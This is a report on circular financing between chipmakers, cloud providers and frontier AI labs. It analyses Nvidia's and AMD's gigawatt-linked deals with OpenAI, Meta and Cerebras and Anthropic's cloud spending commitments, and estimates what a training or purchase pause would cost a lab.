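# Circular financing between chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier AI labs

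## What circular financing is and what stopping would mean

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that buys the supplier's products. In the AI industry, the suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies, and their customers include the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The funding may be an investment, a loan or a promise to cover somebody else's bill, and part of it comes back to the supplier as sales.

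Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), used to train and run AI models. They want large orders early because they have to reserve factory capacity and memory long before they deliver. Cloud providers fill data centers with those chips and rent out the computing. The big providers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, while newer firms called "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, do little besides rent out computing. Cloud providers want customers on long contracts because lenders will finance a data center against the income from signed contracts. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their models, and they need a great deal of computing before they have the revenue to pay for it.

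These businesses overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models. *The AI supply chain*, a paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, which central banks own), adds training data and applications to these three layers and describes how big technology firms have spread across all five.

Economists also differ on what makes a deal circular. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), also from the BIS, counts any case in which an investor and the company it invested in traded with each other at some point between 2021 and 2025, whether or not a contract links the investment to the trade. The count therefore includes customers that finance their suppliers and pairs of firms that sell to each other. Suppliers financing customers made up 64% of the circular relationships, and this is the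 pattern relevant to a lab's freedom to stop. Journalists tend to use a narrower test, in which a single deal must include both the funding and the purchase.

### One loop in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider pays $10 billion for a 10% stake in an AI lab. The lab signs a contract to rent computing from the provider for $7 billion a year over five years, or $35 billion in total.

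| Event | What the cloud provider records | What the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| The deal closes | 10 less cash, a stake worth 10, and 35 of backlog (revenue under contract but not yet earned) | 10 more cash, 10 of new shares, and a future commitment of 35 that does not count as debt |
| Each year of service | 7 of revenue, less the cost of running the machines | 7 of expense |
| A new investor buys in at double the price | A stake now worth 20, and a gain of 10 with no cash behind it | No profit, but an easier time raising money |

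The provider's 10 covers the first 17 months of rent. The other 25 must come from the lab's customers, other investors or lenders, so less than a third of the rent is the provider's own money coming back. Real deals have relied more on borrowing. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, reviews 14 circular transactions since 2023. It counts about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt against $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

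Suppose the provider spends 16 on chips from a chipmaker to serve the contract. The chipmaker records 16 of revenue on delivery, while the provider spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chips. If it expects to use them for four years, it records 4 a year. If the chipmaker had also supplied the original 10, the loop would run through three companies, and no single company's accounts would show the whole loop.

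Suppose the lab stops after two years. It has paid 14, of which 10 came from the provider. If each dollar of rent costs the provider 60 cents to serve, two years of service cost 8.4. The provider is then 4.4 out of pocket and owns a tenth of a lab that has just stopped growing. The shortfall is larger if the provider had already built capacity for all five years. Whether the lab still owes the remaining 21 depends on the contract.

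The US Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 described a form of circular financing that relies more on credit and less on cash. Smaller computing and AI companies borrow to buy GPUs and pledge the chips as collateral, and the GPU makers often guarantee the chips' future value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The chip designers and the largest cloud companies usually also take equity stakes in these borrowers, and Fed staff called this combination "circular financing". In a slump, the supplier could lose on both the guarantee and the shares, and Fed staff inferred that these companies may be far more exposed than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quotes Fed staff as saying that strong companies can support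 weaker ones this way "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets".

### Neither fraud nor ordinary credit

Circular AI deals differ from fraudulent round trips because the chips arrive, the data centers draw power and people pay to use the models. In a fraudulent round trip, two firms pass money back and forth so that each can report sales, without exchanging anything of use. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, even Baker (2026), a critic of the practice, sees nothing wrong with a big company investing in a promising startup that happens to be its customer. A company could still misreport such a deal, and poor disclosure would make that harder to catch. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS has complained that companies often disclose the terms poorly and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once.

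Sellers have long financed their buyers, a practice known by the older and broader term vendor financing. Frost and colleagues give the usual economic defense, which is that a supplier can see more easily than an outside lender how intensively a customer uses its product and how fast the customer's business is growing. But ordinary supplier credit is a loan against goods, and the supplier mainly wants to be repaid. An AI supplier that takes shares in a lab is also betting on the lab's future, and its investment makes the sales figures harder to interpret. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes it hard to gauge intrinsic demand, meaning roughly what customers would buy without the supplier's help.

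Venture investors normally press startups to spend less on computing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this discipline disappears when the investor also sells the computing. The paper's larger thesis is that the "foundation model era" is over because open models have caught up and costly training runs no longer protect a lab from competitors. The argument about investors does not depend on that thesis, and simple arithmetic can test it. In the invented loop, the provider owns a tenth of the lab and keeps 40 cents of each dollar of rent as profit. If the lab rents a dollar of computing it does not need, the provider earns 40 cents on the rental and loses about 10 cents on its stake. A supplier gains from computing the lab does not need whenever its profit margin is larger than its share of the lab.

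While computing is scarce, the provider earns nothing extra from the lab's waste, because it could have sold the same hours to somebody else. And a lab that wastes enough will go bankrupt still owing the provider rent.

### The instruments

Suppliers use a handful of instruments, and a lab that stops buying fares differently under each.

An investor can buy shares in tranches, paying each instalment only when the customer meets a condition. In AI deals, the condition is often that a certain amount of computing has been installed, measured in gigawatts of electric power drawn by the data centers. Nvidia's offer to OpenAI worked this way. A lab that stops early keeps the money it has received but doesn't get the rest.

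A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price before a set date. The holder usually earns it in steps, a process called vesting. AMD gave OpenAI warrants on AMD's own shares that vest as OpenAI installs AMD's chips, so the supplier is paying its customer in stock. If OpenAI stopped installing the chips, it would lose the warrants that had not yet vested.

Cloud credits are prepaid computing time that the lab can spend only with the cloud company that issued them. An investor that pays in credits is certain that the lab will spend them on its services, and the lab cannot use them for wages or for a rival's machines.

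A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. A buyer that stops therefore still owes cash, whereas stopping under tranches and warrants means losing gains.

A guarantee is a supplier's promise to pay a lender or landlord if somebody else fails to. Under a residual value guarantee, the supplier covers the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. For example, if it guaranteed 40 for used chips and they fetch 25, it pays 15. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Information, explains that Nvidia's equity in the neoclouds helps cover the part of the cost that lenders will not finance in full, while its guarantees make the data centers and their chips easier to finance. If a tenant defaults on a guaranteed lease, much of the loss moves from the landlord to the chipmaker.

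### How firm a commitment is

News reports put all of these in dollars, and some of the dollars are much firmer than others.

The least reliable figure is the press total, which a company announces or a reporter adds up. It may include amounts quoted as "up to" some maximum and count the same money at several points in the chain. In the invented loop, the 10, 35 and 16 add up to 61, although the lab will pay only 35.

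A letter of intent is a little firmer. It is a signed statement of what the parties plan to agree to, and its main terms are usually not binding. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 2025 Bloomberg passage saying that Nvidia had "agreed" to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, but the two companies had announced only a letter of intent.

A court can enforce a signed contract, but its conditions and exit clauses determine how much of the headline sum the buyer owes. A take-or-pay contract that the buyer can't exit cheaply is a stronger commitment. Money already paid is the strongest, because the buyer can't cancel it by changing its mind later. Even a strong contract is worth only what the debtor can pay, which matters when the debtor is a lab that spends more than it earns.

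An obligation can also be legally binding without being likely to cost much. The Federal Reserve's total of more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations at seven technology companies includes guarantees that are fully binding but may never cost the guarantor anything. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) stresses that the "potential maximum" in the official wording is a ceiling, and that a guarantor pays only after a trigger such as a tenant's insolvency.

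### Three kinds of pause

A lab can pause in different ways. In a training pause, it stops training stronger models. In a release pause, it stops releasing stronger models but may keep training them. In a purchase pause, it stops buying new computing capacity. People who call for a pause in AI development usually mean a training or release pause, but the supplier deals depend mostly on purchases.

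The mismatch matters because much of the same hardware can be used both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, or serving, which runs the finished model for users. Grogan describes training as a large, infrequent outlay and inference as the running cost that follows. If a supplier pays a lab for each gigawatt installed, the lab receives the same amount whether it uses that capacity to train a new model or serve an old one. In principle, it could stop training, use the machines to serve paying customers and still receive the supplier's payments.

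A lab that skipped a frontier training run might even be better off for a while, because it would save the cost of the run. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, treats training as a cost and inference that customers pay for as the only demand that pays back investment in computing capacity. Matsuoka puts the cost of a single frontier run at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026, rising to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030.

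How long this would last is much less clear. Customers can leave for a rival with a better model. The lab also ordered its machines expecting to run stronger models on them. If demand for its existing models doesn't fill that capacity, a pause in training would lead the lab to pause its purchases too within a few orders. One option is to sublet the unused capacity. Matsuoka notes that xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded, leased its entire Colossus 1 data center, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. That worked because Anthropic wanted the computing power, and there would be fewer takers if all the labs paused together.

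During a release pause, a lab keeps using its chips and its suppliers can keep selling, but the lab loses the revenue that new models would have brought in and has less money to pay those suppliers. A purchase pause means that, under the lab's contracts, later tranches of funding do not arrive, warrants do not vest, and the lab owes minimum payments on capacity it may not want.

### What would count as evidence

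Stopping would be expensive even for a lab that had never taken a supplier's money. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, a BIS economist, has studied the AI boom as a contest in which companies over-commit resources because there are only a few dominant positions to win. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes the resulting report on the "race to commit early through debt and circular financing". If that is right, the race is partly responsible for the circular deals, and a lab without them would still be in it. Any measure of how far the deals reward a lab for continuing to scale and penalize it for stopping should therefore count only what they add to the existing pressure.

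Contracts are the most direct evidence because they set out what triggers a payment, but companies publish only some of them and redact many of the terms. Company accounts show the size of the sums but reveal little about how anyone would behave under pressure. Renegotiated deals are better evidence of behavior because they show what happened when one side wanted different terms, though wanting a better price is different from wanting to stop. The outcome is known for the telecom companies whose suppliers financed them around 2000, but nobody chose that slump. Lab leaders and their backers have also talked about pausing, but they have an interest in how they sound. Estimates of what a pause would cost a given lab can be no better than the guesses about revenue and contract terms behind them.

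## Nvidia's offer to OpenAI and AMD's warrants, which pay by the gigawatt

The two deals that link a supplier's money most directly to gigawatts both involve OpenAI. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced its offer as a letter of intent on September 22, 2025, and its smaller rival AMD announced OpenAI's warrant on October 6. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that the letter had still not led to a definitive agreement. AMD and OpenAI, by contrast, had signed a contract, and AMD published much of it.

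### Nvidia's letter of intent

NVIDIA (2025) and OpenAI jointly announced a plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of data centers running on Nvidia's systems, which would take millions of GPUs. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion", releasing the money as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. OpenAI was due to start with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the second half of 2026.

The wording favored Nvidia, because it set a minimum for OpenAI's side of the deal ("at least") but only a maximum for Nvidia's ("up to"), and "intends" is not a promise. Nvidia's money also depended on the chips being deployed, not just bought, so a late power connection could have delayed it just as a decision to pause would.

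Reuters reported that Nvidia would start by investing $10 billion and would receive non-voting shares, according to TechRadar. Those shares would not have let Nvidia outvote a board that wanted to build more slowly, so any pressure to keep building would have come from the payment schedule and Nvidia's importance as a supplier.

New Street Research, a firm of stock analysts, estimated that for every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI, it would get back $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). OpenAI would in effect pay for about 29% of the chips with its own shares and the other 71%, or $25 billion, in cash. Over the full 10 gigawatts, the chips would cost $350 billion, of which $250 billion would have to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders and other investors. Other analysts thought the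 deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion, which would reduce the part paid in shares to 20%.

If OpenAI had stopped after three gigawatts, it would have received $30 billion and spent $105 billion on chips, assuming New Street's ratio and one $10 billion instalment per gigawatt. It would have lost the remaining $70 billion of investment, but avoided $245 billion of purchases and kept the shares it would otherwise have given Nvidia. On these terms, the offer made growth easier to pay for but carried no penalty for stopping.

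OpenAI risked making commitments before Nvidia's money arrived, because a data center needs land, power and a building long before its chips. If OpenAI had committed to those for the later gigawatts and counted on Nvidia's money to help fill the buildings, each missed instalment would have left it $10 billion short.

Besides providing cash, Nvidia's backing made it cheaper to borrow from others. Kahn reports that startups building data centers have paid up to 15% interest, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's support brought OpenAI and CoreWeave closer to the lower range. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to parents co-signing a mortgage. If OpenAI borrowed the whole $25 billion for one gigawatt, paying 9% instead of 15% would save it $1.5 billion a year. A lab that stopped buying from Nvidia might have to pay more interest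 on its next loan.

Kahn also describes plans for Nvidia to lease chips to OpenAI. Nvidia would still own the chips and bear the risk that nobody wanted them later. Short leases would make it easier for OpenAI to stop.

### AMD's warrant, clause by clause

The terms of the other deal are in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. AMD attached a copy of the warrant to the filing.

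AMD's warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares outstanding in April 2026, according to the cover of its quarterly report (AMD, 2026), so the warrant covers the equivalent of roughly a tenth of the company.

The opening paragraph describes the warrant as an "incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases" of AMD's products, and the companies agree in a tax clause to treat it as "a sales discount or allowance". The main difference from Nvidia's offer is that Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares for its money, whereas AMD provides its own shares in return for orders.

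The first tranche of OpenAI's AMD warrant vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and all 160 million shares vest only once OpenAI's purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also hit a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the final tranche, so OpenAI could buy all six gigawatts and still not receive all the shares.

**Conditions on exercise.** OpenAI cannot buy even the vested shares until it meets further technical and commercial conditions. AMD (2025) described these in its press release on the deal as milestones "required to enable AMD deployments at scale". The milestones seem to be engineering work, such as getting OpenAI's software to run well on AMD's chips, but the details are secret.

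AMD and OpenAI announced a "6 gigawatt agreement", but OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. The filing records no firm order for the other five, and the warrant is meant to give OpenAI an incentive to buy them.

The warrant expires at 5 p.m. Eastern time on October 5, 2030. Unvested shares then lapse, as do vested shares that OpenAI cannot yet exercise. AMD must deliver the shares that OpenAI can exercise, even if OpenAI has not asked for them.

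**Early termination.** OpenAI also loses any shares it has not yet earned if AMD ends the supply agreement early "for cause", which in most contracts means a serious breach by the other side. Pausing is therefore riskiest during the first gigawatt, because refusing chips that OpenAI had firmly ordered might give AMD grounds to end the agreement. If OpenAI took the first gigawatt and then ordered nothing more, it would not break any purchase commitment that appears in the filing.

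OpenAI cannot normally sell the AMD warrant outside its corporate group, so it can't raise cash from shares it hasn't yet earned. Once AMD has issued the shares, OpenAI may sell them on the market, and AMD has agreed to help with the paperwork for large sales. OpenAI could spend the proceeds on more AMD chips. The cash would come from whoever bought the shares, while AMD's existing shareholders would be left with a smaller part of the company.

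AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and exercise conditions. Outsiders know where the vesting steps start and end, but not how many shares vest at each step, what the intermediate price targets are, or how long the share price must stay above them. The filing's exhibits also omit the supply agreement, which may define "cause" and may let OpenAI postpone deliveries. A right to postpone would matter a great deal in a pause.

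### What the shares are worth

If AMD's shares trade at $600 and OpenAI has met every condition, its warrant for 160 million shares is worth $96 billion. The latest price is lower, at $448.31 on the morning of December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). At that price, 160 million shares would be worth $71.7 billion, but OpenAI could not earn all of them because the final tranche requires a $600 share price.

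AMD's share price has already exceeded the $600 target. It reached about $658.52 on October 6, 2026, then fell as low as $370.40 in November, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026). Whether a brief rise above $600 counts depends on the redacted schedule. AMD's summary mentions "stock performance thresholds" as well as price targets, which may mean that the stock is assessed over a longer period. Between the October high and the November low, the paper value of the full warrant fell from $105 billion to $59 billion.

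If the shares vest evenly, which AMD has not confirmed, OpenAI would earn 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth $16 billion at $600 a share and $12 billion at the latest price. If AMD put more of the shares in the later tranches, OpenAI would earn more for the last gigawatts than for the first.

That reward is large relative to the price of the chips, though that price is uncertain. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said AMD expected "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from a similar deal with Meta, MarketBeat reported. Shares worth $12 billion amount to a 60% discount if a gigawatt of chips costs $20 billion, or 40% if it costs $30 billion. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a Swedish news report (Colliander, 2026), cites Reuters as putting Meta's possible purchases at up to $60 billion over five years. That would be only $10 billion for each of Meta's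 six gigawatts, which is less than the shares are now worth and fits poorly with Hu's description, so the $60 billion probably leaves something out.

The size of the discount determines whether a lab saves money by stopping early. If the warrant vests evenly, a lab that stops after one gigawatt gives up five-sixths of it, worth about $60 billion at the latest share price. If chips cost $20 billion a gigawatt, the lab avoids $100 billion of purchases and comes out $40 billion ahead, before counting the income the machines would have earned. AMD's share price would have to reach $750 for the free shares to cover the cost of the chips. Above that price, a lab that could sell its shares at the market price would have a reason to buy chips it had no use for, leaving aside the cost of housing and powering them.

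The discount can change the lab's behavior only on chips it would not have bought at full price. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives had helped some of AMD's sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more, according to Colliander. If O'Donnell is right, OpenAI would have bought some of these chips anyway, and for those the warrant adds little to the pressure to keep scaling.

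### A year's pause against a fixed deadline

The warrant's end date is fixed, so a lab that stops buying for a year also loses a year in which to earn shares. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI had 46 months left. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) noted in November that AMD had only recently begun shipping the MI450, so the table assumes for simplicity that all six gigawatts are still to come. It also assumes even vesting, a steady pace of buying and an original plan to reach six gigawatts exactly at the deadline.

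| Length of purchase pause | Months left for buying | Pace needed to reach 6 gigawatts | Gigawatts bought at the original pace | Value of shares lost at the original pace, at $448.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 1.57 a year | 6.0 | 0 |
| One year | 34 | 2.12 a year | 4.4 | $18.7 billion |
| Two years | 22 | 3.27 a year | 2.9 | $37.4 billion |

After a one-year pause, OpenAI would have to buy about 35% faster than planned or give up roughly a quarter of the shares. The loss could be bigger if shares vest only at whole gigawatts. In that case, buying 4.4 gigawatts would earn OpenAI only four of the six vesting steps, and it would lose about $24 billion of stock. If OpenAI had planned to finish a year early, however, it would lose no shares.

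The timing of the pause matters as much as its length. A lab that pauses in 2027 has almost three years to catch up, if AMD can supply the chips and there is power to run them, while one that pauses in October 2029 has no time left. The deadline also gives a lab a reason to rush once a pause ends, which is a problem if the pause was meant to let safety work catch up with computing power.

The share-price targets make it more expensive for OpenAI to stop buying. If it announced that it would stop, investors would expect lower sales at AMD and the shares would probably fall. OpenAI would then own less valuable stock and be further from its next target. A pause by all the large labs would be worse, since chip companies' shares tend to fall together. On the morning AMD traded at $448.31, it was down almost 9%, and Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron were each down nearly 8%.

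The amendment clause lets the two companies change or waive any term by written consent, so AMD could extend the deadline, lower a price target or count delayed orders as on time. It would have some reason to agree, because an extension might keep a customer that has no obligation to buy more than the first gigawatt. It could also refuse, or ask for a larger firm order in return. The contract does not indicate how willing AMD would be. Because of a confidentiality clause, outsiders might learn of a private understanding only if securities law required one of the companies to disclose it.

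### Pausing training while the chips keep coming

The published conditions cover how many chips OpenAI buys and AMD's share price. None of them involves training, so OpenAI could keep earning shares during a training pause. The secret exercise conditions might complicate this, but a requirement to train ever larger models would not match AMD's description of those conditions well. A release pause need not stop the vesting either, as long as OpenAI can still pay for the chips.

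Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates also count toward the six gigawatts, as do indirect purchases through third parties, which the filing calls "Authorized Purchasers". A cloud company could borrow money, buy AMD's chips and rent them to OpenAI, while OpenAI received the shares. OpenAI would then owe rent instead of the purchase price, so it would need less money upfront for each further gigawatt.

A roughly similar deal appeared in November 2026. TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). That is just under 8% of six gigawatts. If the capacity counts toward AMD's warrant and the shares vest evenly, OpenAI would earn about 12 million shares, worth $5.5 billion at the latest price. The companies have not disclosed whether it counts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's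 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). TensorWave runs only 35 megawatts today and plans to have more than 450 by early 2028.

Third-party buying makes it harder to define a pause in purchases. If OpenAI stopped ordering chips but TensorWave kept filling its data centers under the existing contract, OpenAI might still earn shares. It would also still be bound by its rental contract. The first capacity is due in 2027, so a six-year term would run well past the warrant's expiry in 2030, when OpenAI could still owe years of rent but have no more shares to earn.

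### Warrants for Meta and from other chipmakers

In February 2026, AMD used almost the same contract for Meta, which develops its own AI models. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, with full vesting at six gigawatts and a final share-price target of $600. The first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and Meta, like OpenAI, made a binding commitment for that gigawatt only. Third-party purchases count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates, a limit that does not appear in AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant.

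Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising profits, so it needs a supplier's help less than OpenAI does, and the warrant is mainly a discount. In AMD's announcement (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the deal was partly for "efficient inference compute". Meta could still use chips bought to serve users if training paused, and buying them would keep earning it AMD shares.

The two customers now have an interest in each other's spending. If Meta buys more AMD chips, AMD's shares should rise, bringing OpenAI closer to its price targets. If either customer stops buying, the other's warrant is likely to lose value. Colliander calculates that the two would together own a little over 16% of AMD if they earned all the shares in their warrants, a holding worth about $170 billion at a share price of around $540. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios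 racks start running* that AMD also plans to put $1 billion into a share offering by Meta, a small sum for a company of Meta's size.

OpenAI has a similar warrant from Cerebras, a smaller maker of AI chips that also runs data centers for its customers. Claw Times reports that in December 2025 Cerebras granted OpenAI the right to up to 33.4 million non-voting shares, and that the warrant vests in full only if OpenAI buys two gigawatts of computing power. The contract covers 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028, so to earn all the shares OpenAI would also have to take up its whole option on a further 1.25 gigawatts through 2030.

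| | AMD's warrant for OpenAI | AMD's warrant for Meta | Cerebras's warrant for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | October 2025 | February 2026 | December 2025 |
| Shares | Up to 160 million | Up to 160 million | Up to 33.4 million, non-voting |
| Purchases needed for full vesting | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| Capacity under contract, without options | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | 0.75 gigawatts |
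| Time limit | Warrant ends October 5, 2030 | Warrant ends February 23, 2031 | Option to buy more runs through 2030 |

Unlike the AMD warrants, the Cerebras deal includes a loan from the customer to the supplier. In January 2026, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to build data centers. Cerebras has told investors that it expects OpenAI to provide a substantial part of its revenue over the next several years, so if OpenAI stopped buying, it could weaken a company that owes it money. OpenAI can end some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers late. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the hardware to make its models respond faster, another use that a pause in training would not affect.

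Other chipmakers have started to offer shares too. Marvell, which helps large companies design their own chips, has given Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its stock, according to Colliander.

AMD's deal with Anthropic is closer to Nvidia's offer. In July 2026, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of MI450 chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the lab (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027. If AMD invested the full amount evenly across both gigawatts, it would come to $2.5 billion a gigawatt, about a fifth of what OpenAI's warrant is worth per gigawatt at the latest price. Anthropic would also have to give up some equity in return.

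## Cloud companies' investments that return as cloud spending

AMD can hand over shares each time it delivers a gigawatt of chips. A cloud company sells computing over many years, so it usually recovers its investment through the lab's separate commitment to rent that computing.

The cloud company can buy shares or lend through convertible notes, which are loans that may later turn into shares. It can pay in cash or in cloud credits. Credits are cheaper for the cloud company. If a dollar of computing costs it 60 cents to supply, as in the invented loop, it can buy $10 billion of shares with credits that cost it $6 billion to supply. A lab that stopped training could still use its credits to serve customers.

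An investor that pays cash needs another way to bring the money back, such as an exclusivity clause or a take-or-pay commitment. An exclusivity clause stops the lab from renting elsewhere but sets no minimum, so a lab that pauses its renting owes nothing extra. A take-or-pay commitment requires the lab to pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it, so a pause could leave it owing billions.

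### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI made Microsoft's cloud, Azure, its exclusive provider. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment, which press reports put at $10 billion, and Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That November, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion and that a significant part of the funding was computing on Azure. If OpenAI had stopped training models in 2023, it might have lost later instalments, but no public evidence suggests that it would have owed Microsoft a minimum payment.

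Microsoft loosened the exclusivity in January 2025, keeping only a right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new computing that OpenAI wanted. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm and Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in it. In return, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had pledged to invest since 2019.

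The companies have not published that contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a newsletter's tracker of computing deals, lists no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's purchase commitments, and OpenAI has made no public filing that would supply them. A purchase pause could leave OpenAI paying for idle machines if the $250 billion is a take-or-pay promise, but it might cost OpenAI little if the company has wide rights to delay or cut its orders.

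Microsoft already receives a large part of what OpenAI spends. In the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (roughly the direct cost of running its products) and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. Half of that total would be $17 billion, more than Microsoft had pledged to invest in total.

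### What the Federal Trade Commission found

A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that cloud companies' partnerships with AI labs required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own services. In January 2024 the FTC had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The report is the best independent evidence that the spending was a condition of the investment and not a coincidence, which was possible because a lab needs a cloud provider anyway.

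The staff also found that cloud companies had received rights to some of the labs' revenue and, depending on the deal, consultation, control and exclusivity rights. They warned that switching providers could become expensive for both contractual and technical reasons. A lab that has spent years tuning its software for one company's chips can't quickly move it to another's. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the staff's discussion of possible harm to competition, which he considered speculative. His dissent does not affect the finding about required spending, which describes contract terms.

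FTC staff described labs spending part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. A lab required to do this can stop early, having spent mostly its investor's money. In the 2026 contracts, by contrast, labs promised to spend several times the investment, so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors.

### What Anthropic owes three cloud companies

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed far more than OpenAI has. On October 26 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and it amended the filing three times before the sale.

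The first version set Anthropic's minimum spending at about $114.5 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, as Zinner explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic must pay these sums "regardless of actual usage". They total $269 billion, as in Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

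A week later, the first amendment raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion and left the other two unchanged, bringing the total to $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found the same figures for Google and Amazon in the November 10 amendment. Google and Anthropic kept amending their hosting agreement through October, so a late change to it probably accounts for the extra $6.8 billion.

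An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Google and other companies are due to supply between 2028 and 2031. These payments depend on delivery, prices and deployment, and Anthropic leaves them out of its table of obligations.

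If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference (a "true-up"), subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or roughly $34 billion in total.

If Anthropic used no Google capacity for a year, the amount it owed would depend on when the companies calculate the true-up. If they did so every year, Anthropic would owe Google about $16.5 billion for capacity it had not used. If they did so only when the contract ends in July 2033, Anthropic could avoid a penalty by spending about 16% more in each of the other years. It is unclear from the published summaries of the filing which method applies.

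A lab that paused purchases would normally keep using the machines it already had, so its computing wouldn't fall to zero. It could still fall short of its commitments, because the spending committed in its existing contracts rises over time. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) charts Anthropic's longer-term committed spending, which covers the three clouds, leases and some other suppliers. The filing's table of obligations alone shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. Leases that have not yet begun and later commitments raise the total to about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Even without new contracts, the amounts in the table rise from about $21 billion a year in late 2026 to more than twice that in 2028. A pause that only ruled out new orders would leave this growth in place, so Anthropic would have to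 pay for idle capacity to hold its computing at the late 2026 level.

Anthropic can end the three cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, so this right may be useful. Anthropic cannot cancel any of the agreements just because it decides that it should slow down.

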